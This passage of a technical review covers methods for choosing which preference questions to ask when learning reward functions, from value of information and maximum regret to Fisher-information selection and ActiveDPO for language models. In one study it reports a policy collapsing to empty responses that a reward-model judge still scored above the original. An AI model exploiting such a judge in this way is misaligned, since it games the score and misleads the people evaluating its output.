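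The questions were also fairly easy by the measure used for trajectory comparisons. In the first question, s was on average 0.41 away from the point where the woman would be indifferent, although this distance fell to 0.13 by the third question. The answers came from stored utility functions, so the study doesn't show how often women would have answered wrongly.

### When no single answer changes the decision

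Deciding when to stop asking questions is simpler with value of information than with information gain. In Boutilier (2002), *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, a question is worth asking if its value exceeds the utility lost by asking it. The designer still has to decide how much utility a minute of someone's time is worth, but doesn't have to convert bits into utility.

However, Boutilier shows that a system that looks only one question ahead can stop asking much too early. In his example, six outcomes are arranged in a circle. The user likes two neighbouring outcomes, but the system doesn't know which two. Liked outcomes are worth 0.9 to 1 and the others 0 to 0.1. Six of the seven decisions each lead to one of two neighbouring outcomes with equal probability. The seventh always leads to a safe outcome worth 0.7 to 0.8.

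The safe decision is best at first, with an expected utility of 0.75 against 0.35 for each of the others. Suppose the system asks whether the user likes outcome 6 and the answer is yes. The second liked outcome could be 5 or 1, so the best gamble has an expected utility of 0.725, still less than the safe decision. If the answer is no, the gambles look even worse. No single answer changes the decision, so every question has a value of zero, and the system recommends the safe outcome without asking anything. Yet three well-chosen questions, if answered correctly, always identify the pair and raise the expected utility to 0.95. They are worth asking because the gain of 0.20 exceeds their total penalty of 0.06, using Boutilier's figure of 0.02 per question.

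Expected information gain does not get stuck here, because the question about outcome 6 gives 0.92 bits whether or not it changes the decision. Counting bits therefore has the advantage of including progress that improves decisions only later. But information gain would also assign a full bit to asking whether the safe outcome is worth more or less than 0.75, even though neither answer would change the decision.

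Boutilier plans the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting when part of the situation is hidden. Here the hidden part is the user's utility function. At each step, the system either asks a question, which carries a penalty and changes its beliefs, or makes a final decision, which ends the process. A question's value then includes what the system could gain from later questions.

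Solving this exactly is infeasible because both the utility functions and the possible questions are continuous. Boutilier approximated the values in advance, which took about 3.3 hours for a problem with only four outcomes. Choosing a question then took a few hundredths of a second. The approximation was loose enough that the system sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions.

### Questions that are also good recommendations

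Even looking one question ahead can take too much computation, because the system has to find the best decision after every possible answer to every question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions that ask the user to pick a favourite from a set. The set with the highest value of information is also the best set to recommend, the one from which the user's pick has the highest expected utility.

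When people answer without error, no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set. Asking the user to choose from a set is worth at least as much as recommending that set, because the system can give the user whatever they pick. The system could do better by using the answer to recommend something outside the set. But then it could have put those better options in the set to begin with, and the user's pick from them would be at least as good.

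In the coffee example, trajectories A and B each have an expected reward of 4.2 because the user's type is unknown. If the user chooses between them without error, the expected reward rises to 5.3, so the comparison adds 1.1. Adding options to a recommendation set also has diminishing returns, so a greedy method can build the set one option at a time. Viappiani and Boutilier give worst-case guarantees for users who make mistakes.

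The subtitle of their later summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, states that there is no tradeoff between exploration and exploitation, meaning that the system doesn't have to choose between showing good options and learning from the answer. Dennler and colleagues found that people shown the options with the most information gain complained that they didn't see the robot improving. Showing options that are both good and informative could help with this.

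### Maximum regret

The problem with the colour question also arises with robot rewards, because many different weights can lead to the same best trajectory. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors for a simulated driving task and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the resulting losses in driving quality took only a few distinct values.

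Regret is the loss from following the best path for one set of weights when another set is correct. Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, had earlier used questions to reduce the worst-case regret of a decision. The method of Wilde and colleagues samples weight vectors and computes the best path for each. For every pair of weight vectors u and v, with best paths Pᵤ and Pᵥ, it calculates

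score = P(u) · P(v) · [r(Pᵤ, v) + r(Pᵥ, u)]

where P(u) and P(v) are the current probabilities of the two weight vectors, and r(Pᵤ, v) is the cost of path Pᵤ divided by the lowest possible cost, both measured with the weights v. The system shows the person the two paths with the highest score. A pair scores well if both weight vectors are plausible and each one's best path would be bad for the other.

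In the cargo example, it is easier to measure regret as a difference in reward. A question about colour then scores zero because both preferences lead to the same route. If the cargo is fragile, the fast route loses 9.5 more than the slow one, and if it isn't, the slow route loses 0.5 more than the fast one. With a 10% chance of fragile cargo, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 × (9.5 + 0.5) = 0.9. The score is highest at a 50% chance, where it reaches 2.5. Entropy is also highest at 50%, but the value of information is highest at 5%. The regret score leaves out which route the robot would take without asking, so large disagreements raise it even if the current choice already avoids most of the danger.

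The researchers compared this method with expected information gain on three simulated tasks, with ten questions each:

- **Driving with four features.** Both methods found about equally good paths, although information gain learned the weights more accurately.
- **Driving with additional features.** With maximum regret, the average path error was close to zero by the eighth question. With information gain, the median was still about 5% after ten, and the worse runs reached 20%.
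- **A mobile robot with 19 weights**, 18 of them for areas that a user wanted it to visit or avoid. Maximum regret found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. Information gain had an average error of about 15% after eight.

In the driving tasks, the questions chosen by maximum regret compared optimal paths, while those chosen by information gain compared random ones, which could have favoured maximum regret. But the researchers report that using optimal paths for information gain made no difference in those tasks, and both methods used the same paths in the third task.

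Choosing questions by maximum regret also made them easier. In the simpler driving task, the simulated user had on average a 94% chance of answering correctly, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain. Two paths with high regret differ a lot in quality for at least one kind of user, so the questions can be easier even though the method has no term for ease. Wilde and colleagues left a study with real people for future work.

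The main practical difficulty is that the system must be able to compute the best trajectory for any reward function, which is often the hardest part of the whole problem.

### Information about the difference between two policies

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), also start from behaviour, but they still measure questions in bits. Their method, IDRL, works with policies and their returns, which are the total rewards they are expected to collect. It keeps a small set of candidate policies by sampling reward functions from the posterior and finding a good policy for each. It then chooses a question in two steps:

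1. Find the two candidate policies π₁ and π₂ whose difference in return, G(π₁) − G(π₂), has the highest entropy.
2. Ask the question whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

In the paper's example, a robot collects food for someone in a small maze. It can ask how much the person likes each of four foods, but it has time for only four moves. Two routes could be best, and both pass the cherry and miss the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. The robot therefore needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function asks about all four foods.

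Suppose the ratings are independent, each with variance 1. The difference between the two routes is the apple's rating minus the corn's, which has variance 2. Learning the apple's exact rating reduces this variance to 1, and then learning the corn's exact rating reduces it to 0. Learning only the cherry's rating leaves the variance at 2, though it gives just as much information about the reward function as learning the apple's or the corn's. With a Gaussian process, a model in which all the uncertainty is Gaussian, both steps of IDRL amount to comparing variances like these.

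Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against maximising information about which policy is best. The system would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and it would waste questions on telling apart policies that are almost equally good. Step 1 avoids the second problem because when the system is sure that two policies have similar returns, it has little uncertainty about the difference between those returns.

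The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated robot had to learn from ratings of short clips to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. The table gives the loss in return after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions by information gain did no better than choosing them at random in these tasks. It spread the questions along the whole corridor, while IDRL began with clips near the start and moved farther along as the learned policy improved. IDRL found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function.

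IDRL's advantage varies with the task. In the driving simulation, it was only slightly better than information gain. With neural reward models in a set of standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions in a few. In the corridor tasks, it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the other methods. Computing the candidate policies only once cut this to between 10 and 20 hours but raised the losses to 7.6 and 12.

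### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

A designer may want the system to learn more than the best policy but less than every weight. For instance, the system may need to rank any two trajectories correctly, or work on a different robot from the one in the questions. For such cases, the method in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer supply a function f(w, w′) that measures how similar two reward functions are in the respects that matter.

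The true reward function is unknown, so the system can't measure how close its estimate is. Instead, it draws two reward functions from the posterior and checks how similar they are to each other. If all the remaining candidates are equivalent under f, it has nothing left to learn. The system picks the question that is expected to make such pairs most similar after the answer:

score = Σ E[P(a | w) · P(a | w′) · f(w, w′)] / P(a)

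The sum is over the answers, and the expectation is over two independent draws from the current posterior. The formula follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probability of each reward function w by P(a | w) / P(a) after an answer a, so the probability of a pair gets two such factors. Weighting by the probability of the answer cancels one P(a) and leaves the other in the denominator. As with the second form of information gain, the system doesn't have to compute a new posterior for each candidate question.

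For the coffee example, let f be 0 if two reward functions rank trajectories the same way and −1 if they don't. Before any question, two randomly drawn reward functions disagree half the time, so the average of f is −0.5. The trade-off question raises the average to −0.18, while the question about nearly identical paths raises it only to −0.495. If the system were also unsure about the user's favourite colour, reward functions that differed only in colour would have f = 0, so a question about colour would not raise the average.

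Ellis and colleagues test three choices of f, each of which compares two reward functions. The first measures how well each function predicts the answers implied by the other. The second uses EPIC, a distance that ignores certain changes to a reward function that can't affect the best policy. The third compares how the two functions rank a set of trajectories. Expected information gain is the special case in which f is the log of the posterior probability of w.

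The designer can evaluate f on trajectories from the place where the system will be used, even if the questions come from elsewhere. The experiments tested this kind of transfer in three settings:

- **Artificial data.** Trajectories had 15 features, and 10 of these followed a different distribution in the target setting.
- **A feeding robot.** The system learned where to hold a spoon from simulations of one robot arm, then had to apply this to another model of arm.
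- **Online writing.** The questions compared answers in a Reddit forum about pets' health, and the test was on a forum about philosophy.

The new method learned rewards that transferred better than those from information gain in all three settings. In the writing task, the version based on predicting answers did best even on the measure that the ranking version was designed to improve, so matching f to the goal doesn't guarantee the best result. The comments were real, but the researchers simulated the preferences. They generated 50 random sets of weights for features such as readability and tone, and produced answers that agreed with those weights about 95% of the time.

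### A treatment decision as the target

Giordani, Even and colleagues apply the same idea to medicine in *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (October 2026). Drugs for Parkinson's disease can improve a tremor while worsening thinking or sleep, and doctors disagree about how to weigh these effects. The method learns how to weigh them from comparisons in which a doctor sees two sets of symptoms and says which is better.

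The method estimates the probability Ψ that a patient's outcome under the first of two drugs would be preferable to a similar patient's outcome under the second. If Ψ is above one half, the patient should get the first drug. The method scores each comparison by the information its answer gives about Ψ, averaged over the patients who will need treatment. A comparison with an unpredictable answer can still score zero if it involves a combination of symptoms that neither drug affects.

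The researchers tested this on data for 2,000 partly simulated patients with 13 symptoms each. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000. BALD, the method of Houlsby and colleagues, maximises information about the preferences as a whole. EPIG maximises information about how a doctor would answer each comparison between an outcome under one drug and one under the other.

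| Difference between the drugs | Random | BALD | EPIG | Information about Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

All the selection methods used the same model of the doctor's preferences, so the differences in their results come from what each one targeted. When the drugs lead to nearly the same outcomes, targeting Ψ has no advantage. When the outcomes differ mildly, the gap between targeting Ψ and EPIG had almost closed by 150 comparisons (0.4 against 0.3), so targeting Ψ helps most when there is little time for questions. The doctor was simulated, and real doctors would be less consistent.

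Giordani and colleagues also warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients. The method saves questions by not asking about cases that seldom come up, including some from these groups.

### The case for learning everything

A system that has learned only what its current task requires may have to start again when the task changes. The delivery robot ignored its owner's favourite colour because no route depended on it. If the owner later asks it to choose a gift, that information becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL to find a good policy in a single environment, and they acknowledge that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that works in others.

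The 19-weight task of Wilde and colleagues shows how narrow such learning can be. Each weight but one applied to a single area of a building, and the robot's performance between one start and goal did not predict its performance between others. A route through the east wing, for example, gives no information about the user's preferences in the west wing. If the system had learned all 19 weights exactly, it could have planned any route.

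But learning most of the reward function doesn't bring most of this benefit. In the simpler driving task, Wilde and colleagues measured how well the error in the learned weights and the loss in one traffic situation predicted the loss in new situations. Once the weights were almost exact, with an alignment of about 0.98 or more, the system found the best path every time. At lower alignments, the losses varied widely. The loss in new situations had a correlation of only 0.28 with the error in the weights, compared with 0.92 with the loss in the original situation. So for features that matter everywhere, such as speed and distance to other cars, performance on one task predicted performance on the next better than the accuracy of the weights did.

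It also matters whether the system can ask again later. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a future task in which choosing the wrong colour loses 4 units of reward. Without asking, the robot would guess wrong half the time, so knowing which colour the owner prefers would raise expected reward by 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1, which may outweigh the effort of answering. But if the robot waits, the owner has to answer only in the 5% of cases where the task comes up. Asking now makes sense mainly if the owner might be unavailable then, or if the robot would have to act before it could ask.

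This calculation requires a list of possible tasks, with a probability and a loss for each. The method used by Ellis and colleagues has a looser version of this requirement, because it needs trajectories that represent the target setting. Information gain about the reward function needs no such list, which is the best argument for it when nobody can say what the system will be doing later, for instance after its world model changes. It still depends on the choice of features, so a question about colour can provide one bit of information only if the designer included colour as a feature.

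## Do selected questions beat random ones for neural reward models?

A neural network can learn its own features from raw states or text, so the designer doesn't have to list in advance everything a person might care about. However, computing information gain requires samples from the posterior, and a network has far too many weights for the sampling methods that work with a handful of features. Researchers use several approximations instead, and the benefit of selecting questions depends partly on which one they choose.

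### Why the posterior is hard to sample

Zhou and Biyik use small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each. With 17 measurements of a robot's state as input, such a network has 5,377 weights. A Gaussian posterior over them would need a covariance matrix with about 29 million entries, which record how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in each pair of weights are correlated.

The true posterior isn't Gaussian either. Different sets of weights can fit all the answers so far but predict different answers to new questions, and these sets may lie far apart. A sampler that moves in small steps can stay near one set for its whole run and miss the others. It also has to check each step against every earlier answer.

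There are four common substitutes:

- An ensemble is a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the same answers. Each network counts as one sample from the posterior. Most ensembles have only about five members, because each one needs its own training.
- Dropout trains a single network while switching off a random part of it at each step. Switching off different parts when the system scores questions gives as many samples as it needs.
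- The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a Gaussian around the result. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where a small change in the weights would make the fit to the answers much worse.
- Last-layer sampling trains the whole network in the usual way, then samples only the weights of its final layer. It treats everything that the earlier layers have learned as certain.

All four methods can understate the system's uncertainty. Five networks are a small sample and may agree by chance, which lowers the estimated information gain. The Laplace approximation and last-layer sampling consider only parameter values near one solution.

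### A filter over 200 directions

PreferenceEKF, the method of Zhou and Biyik, relies on evidence that networks have many more weights than they need, so a search along relatively few directions can find good solutions. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on eight warm-up comparisons and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the snapshots differ from each other.
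3. Write the weights as θ = Az + θ\*, where θ\* is the final snapshot, A contains the directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers that give the distance to move along each one.
4. Start with a Gaussian distribution over z and update it after every answer.

The covariance matrix now has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million, and drawing 100 networks from the posterior takes little computation.

The update in step 4 is an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers often use to track a moving object from noisy measurements. Here, the hidden quantity is z and the measurement is the person's answer. The filter moves its best estimate of z by

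K(y − ŷ)

where y is 1 if the person chose A and 0 otherwise, ŷ is the predicted probability of A, and K converts the error in the prediction into changes along the 200 directions. To compute K, the filter replaces the curve of the choice model with a straight line near the current estimate. K is close to zero when the network is very confident, so the filter is slow to correct a confident mistake.

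The filter learns from only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on all the answers so far. Training took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF, about six hours with the Laplace approximation and 13 hours with last-layer sampling. When Zhou and Biyik gave the other methods as little computation as PreferenceEKF, only last-layer sampling, of those methods, still learned well.

### Results on 12 control tasks

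The tasks came from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated robots running and hopping, a robotic hand twirling a pen, and movement through mazes. For each task, the system could choose from 150,000 pairs of short clips. The system asked 60 questions after the eight warm-up comparisons. A simulated user answered according to the usual choice model and made mistakes on roughly 5% to 15% of questions.

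Zhou and Biyik scored each method by how well it predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons, averaged over the whole session so that faster learning raised the score. The table shows how this score changed when the system selected questions by information gain instead of at random.

| Method | Change from selecting questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | +0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | 0.011 |
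| Last-layer sampling | +0.03 | < 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | +0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Zhou and Biyik report that information gain was the only criterion under which selected questions matched or beat random ones for all five methods. The benefit was clear for three methods, while their significance tests found no detectable difference for PreferenceEKF or dropout. They also tried selecting questions by the entropy of the predicted answer and by the disagreement between sampled networks. Neither criterion beat random selection for PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling, the two most accurate methods.

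How a system represented its uncertainty mattered more than how it chose questions. With selected questions, PreferenceEKF scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. Selection added only 0.01 to PreferenceEKF's score, so even with random questions it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selected ones.

The ensemble did poorly partly because it was small. In a separate test with three runs, an ensemble of five gave the correct answer a typical probability of 60%, where guessing would give 50%. An ensemble of 100 reached 73%, close to the 75% to 80% that PreferenceEKF achieved with various numbers of samples. (These percentages are converted from the reported log-likelihoods.)

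PreferenceEKF also has a practical weakness, because its accuracy is sensitive to three settings for the assumed noise. Zhou and Biyik tried a range of values for each. Researchers can check each setting against thousands of test answers generated by a simulated user, but a real user would have to answer all of those questions.

In the main experiments, the networks received measurements of the robot's state. In the experiments that used camera images instead, the system started from 150 labelled comparisons, and the benefit of selecting questions varied across the three tasks.

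Zhou and Biyik then used the learned rewards to train policies on the recorded behaviour. All the methods led to similar policies, which performed as well as a policy trained on the true reward, or slightly worse. So the large differences in how well the rewards predicted answers had little effect on behaviour. This can happen when many errors in a reward don't change the best action. The recordings may also have hidden some differences, because policies trained on recordings of experts tend to copy the experts, largely regardless of the reward.

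### Fisher information for language models

A reward model for a language model scores a response to a prompt, and a person usually compares two responses to the same prompt. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, select these comparisons with a method from classical statistics. They treat the output of the layer before the last as a list of features φ, so the reward is again a weighted sum w·φ. Let d be the difference between the features of the two responses, and p the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. The comparison then contributes

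p(1 − p) d dᵀ

to the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely the answers determine w. With enough answers, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the posterior. D-optimal selection chooses the batch of comparisons that gives the matrix the largest determinant. The determinant grows little if the batch contains several similar comparisons, so the method favours variety.

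This is closely related to expected information gain, because the entropy of a Gaussian depends on the determinant of its covariance matrix. If the calculation includes the answers so far, the expected gain from one further question works out as

I ≈ ½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)s²)

where s² is the variance of the reward gap between the two responses under the current posterior. The table applies this formula to three invented questions.

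| Question | p | s² | Approximate gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable answer, reward gap very uncertain | 0.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Predictable answer, reward gap equally uncertain | 0.9 | 4 | 0.22 |
| Known near-tie | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.007 |

Unlike uncertainty sampling, the formula ranks the first question well above the last. Its values are less reliable as measurements in bits. For p = 0.5 and s² = 100, it gives 2.35 bits, but a yes-or-no answer can provide at most 1 bit on average. A designer could use the formula to rank questions but shouldn't subtract the effort of answering from its values.

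Shen and colleagues compared eight selection strategies on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used existing reward models in place of human annotators, and measured how well each learned reward ranked 500 responses to the same prompt and how good its top choice was. D-optimal selection outperformed the other strategies and varied less between runs, whether or not the calculation included earlier answers. It also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining. Retraining takes only a few minutes because the reward model is a small network on top of fixed features.

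BatchBALD, which uses a Bayesian neural network to estimate the information gain of a whole batch, was one of the weaker strategies. It has nearly the same goal as D-optimal selection but needs a posterior over all the layers. Shen and colleagues suggest that their method is more stable because it fits the earlier layers in the ordinary way and measures uncertainty only in the last one. The method depends on features that already capture what people care about, since it can't detect uncertainty about anything missing from them.

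### Selecting questions with the language model's own gradients

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the model itself as a reward function:

r = c · log [π(response) / π₀(response)]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the response, π₀ is its probability under the model before preference training, and c is a constant. A further term depends only on the prompt and cancels when we compare two responses to it. A response therefore has a high reward if training has made it more likely.

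*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) chooses comparisons for this kind of training. For each response, it computes the gradient of the reward, which shows how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the reward. It then selects pairs whose gradients differ in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered. The score for each pair has the same form as s² in the Fisher formula, with gradients as the features, but it leaves out the factor p(1 − p), so a comparison doesn't score lower because its answer is easy to predict.

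A full gradient is as large as the model, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. They also scale all gradients to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short responses.

The experiments used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions at length. In each round, the models produced 3,000 pairs of responses, and the system chose 50 for labelling. Reward models trained on human preferences supplied the labels and scored the final responses.

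ActiveDPO consistently led to higher scores than random selection. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the summarising task, though, its lead had almost disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect selection methods to give similar results for larger models and for very noisy data.

Lin and colleagues also tested an earlier method that chooses pairs partly for their large differences in predicted reward. It worked well for one model but did worse than random selection for Llama 2. They explain that such pairs are useful early on, when many of the confident predictions are wrong. Later, the predictions are mostly right and the labels only confirm them.

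### Constructing a question instead of searching for one

Scoring every pair in a pool takes time, so Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, instead calculate the best question and then look for a similar one. They represent a user's taste as a point among the items and assume the user prefers whichever item is closer to that point.

Their choice model assumes that people answer unreliably if two items are almost identical or if both are far from what they want. If u and v are the squared distances from the user's point to items A and B, the probability of choosing A is a logistic function of

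(v − u) / (σ√(u² + v²))

where σ sets the amount of noise. For example, with σ = 0.3 and squared distances of 1 and 11, the user picks the closer item 95% of the time. With squared distances of 100 and 110, the difference is the same but the figure falls to 56%. A model that looked only at the difference would treat the two questions as equally easy.

To maximise information gain, Nadagouda and colleagues place the two items on opposite sides of their current estimate of the user's point, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain. They find the best distance between the items with a one-dimensional search.

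If the designer can create any item, the system can ask this ideal question directly. In simulations of tuning a robot's steering controller, asking it directly gave the smallest tracking errors. Selecting questions from a pool came second, sometimes with similar results, and random questions were consistently worse than both.

For text, the ideal question is a pair of points that may not match any existing summaries. The system therefore keeps the real pairs that come closest to the ideal conditions and calculates information gain only for those. With Reddit summaries and a single user, this method predicted preferences about as well as searching the whole pool and took much less time. Keeping 20% of the pairs was faster than keeping 60% but needed more questions for the same accuracy. The experiment fitted only the user's point and did not train a language model.

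### When random selection did just as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from selection in online DPO, where a language model keeps generating new responses and learns from comparisons between them. The selection method, which did not use information gain, first chose the prompts whose responses had the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in implied reward.

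They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Three reward models and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the responses. The table shows how often, on the harmlessness task, two of the stronger judges rated the trained model's response above the one it gave before preference training. Each figure is an average of three runs.

| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
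|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama-3.2-3B | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork reward model | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random questions did better in five of the six cases. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, selected questions led to slightly better scores on general benchmarks for all three models, so neither method was better on both measures.

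The clearest benefit of selection appeared with weaker judges. With DeBERTa, a small reward model, as the judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on the benchmarks with random pairs and 0.4 with selected pairs. Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected ones. Results varied widely between the runs with random pairs, which suggests that training collapsed in only some of them. In one example of collapse, Gemma-2B gradually shifted to returning only empty responses, but the judge still rated these above the original model's responses more than 70% of the time.

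Oh and colleagues conclude that selection may sometimes prevent a collapse but is hard to justify as a default. One cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. The extra time matters a lot when another model supplies the labels almost for free. With human annotators, a few minutes of computing may cost less than the labels it saves, as Lin and colleagues argue in defense of their own slower method.

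### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | What it trains | How it chooses questions | Labels | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Biyik | Reward model for control tasks | Information gain | 60 | Clear benefit for three of five methods |
| Shen and colleagues | Reward model for text | Fisher information | 125 to 1,000 per round | Better than the other strategies |
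| Lin and colleagues | Language model | Differences between gradients | 50 per round | Higher scores than random |
| Oh and colleagues | Language model | Entropy of responses, then reward difference | 10,000 or more | Little or none |

The selection rule is probably part of the explanation. A model may be able to answer a prompt in many ways, giving its responses high entropy, even when the system can predict which answer people would prefer. The rule then chooses pairs with a large reward difference, which favours comparisons whose outcomes the system can already predict. This explanation also fits the results of Shen and colleagues, who tested entropy and reward difference as separate rules and found that both did worse than Fisher information. The rule that did worse than random selection for Llama 2 also relied partly on reward differences.

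The number of labels could also matter. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps with 64 comparisons in each, which requires at least 10,000 labels if each was used up to four times. A random sample of that size probably covers most of what a careful selection would include. Selection can help more when the system can ask only a few dozen questions.

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern language models already contain so much knowledge that almost any set of comparisons is enough to steer them. But Lin and colleagues found that selecting comparisons helped with models of similar size, including Gemma-2B, which appears in both studies. Model size alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. It is unclear whether either result would hold for the much larger models that companies now deploy.

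Some of the difference may come from how the studies measure success. Lin and colleagues scored responses with the same reward models that had supplied the labels, so selection may have helped the language model score well on those particular models. The empty responses from Gemma-2B show that such scores can differ greatly from the quality of the answers.

Researchers could use Fisher information or information gain to select questions in Oh and colleagues' set-up, with both few and many labels. This would show how much of the disagreement comes from the selection rule.

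### Labels from people

In all three studies that trained models on text, other models supplied the labels. Zhou and Biyik also tested their methods on control tasks with preferences that earlier researchers had collected from crowdworkers. None of the five methods predicted these preferences well, and none did better with selected questions than with random ones.

Zhou and Biyik think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences. If some of them want a robot to move fast and others carefully, an answer from one group can undo what the system learned from the other. PreferenceEKF is especially limited here because its Gaussian has only one peak, so it would settle on a reward function somewhere between the two groups' preferences, which might suit neither.

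But individual crowdworkers may also have answered in ways the choice model doesn't predict, for example by judging how clumsy a movement looked. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it pooled everyone's answers. Having one person answer all the questions for a task would remove the differences between people and show whether selection helps with real answers.

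## What happens when the models of the person or the reward are wrong?

A system is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers matches the true reward function or the way the person answers. The crowdworkers whose answers Zhou and Biyik could not predict may be an example. Expected information gain does not reveal misspecification, because the system calculates it entirely from its own assumptions. The system uses the posterior and the choice model to predict the person's answer, and uses the same choice model to calculate how far each answer would move the posterior. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) call the measure self-referential, since anyone who assumes that a wrong model is true will overstate how much they can learn from an experiment.

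### A narrow posterior around a wrong answer

In the coffee example, the system considers only a user who puts people first and one who puts the laptop first. Suppose the real user cares about neither and wants the cup kept away from a vase that isn't among the features. On questions that trade distance to the person against distance to the laptop, avoiding the vase happens to lead the user to pick path A 60% of the time.

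Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of "people first" by 9, and each choice of B divides them by 9. If the system asks another question only when the expected information gain is more than 0.1 bits, it stops as soon as one answer has been chosen two more times than the other. It then assigns 98.8% probability to "people first" in 69% of sessions and to "laptop first" in the other 31%.

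Asking more questions doesn't help. After 12 answers for A and 8 for B, the odds for people first are 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, and another question would be expected to provide only 0.0004 bits of information. The answers do suggest that something is wrong, because a people-first user would choose B about twice in 20 questions, and eight or more times in only one session out of about 2,400. But the posterior depends only on how well the hypotheses fit the answers relative to each other, and laptop first fits even worse.

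In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) construct small adversarial biases in behaviour, designed to do damage, that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person.

### A wrong β

Overestimating how reliably a person answers does more harm than underestimating it. The table shows this for the trade-off question in the coffee example. The actual gain is the average change in the log probability of the true reward function, starting from even odds.

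| Person's β | Assumed β | Gain the system expects, in bits | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.91 | −0.60 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the assumed β is too high, the system would do better not to ask, as with the overrated demonstrations described earlier. If β is too low, the system learns more slowly than it could, but still faster than its model predicts.

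Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, explain this asymmetry more generally. If the person never errs, the true reward function is always among the best explanations of their answers, whatever β the system assumes. If the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They therefore recommend erring toward a low β.

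A wrong β affects both which question the system chooses and how it interprets the answer. In one simulation, comparisons were far more reliable than demonstrations, but the system assumed β = 1 for both. Correcting β mattered mainly for choosing questions, because the system had underestimated how reliable comparisons were. When the assumed β was too high for every kind of answer and demonstrations were the most reliable, correcting it mattered mainly for interpreting the answers.

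Ghosal and colleagues estimated β from 20 calibration answers with known reward functions. In simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the true β. In a study with seven people, where the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery, fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the system could choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison. Outside the laboratory, it may be hard to get people to act on a reward function that someone else gives them, as this calibration requires.

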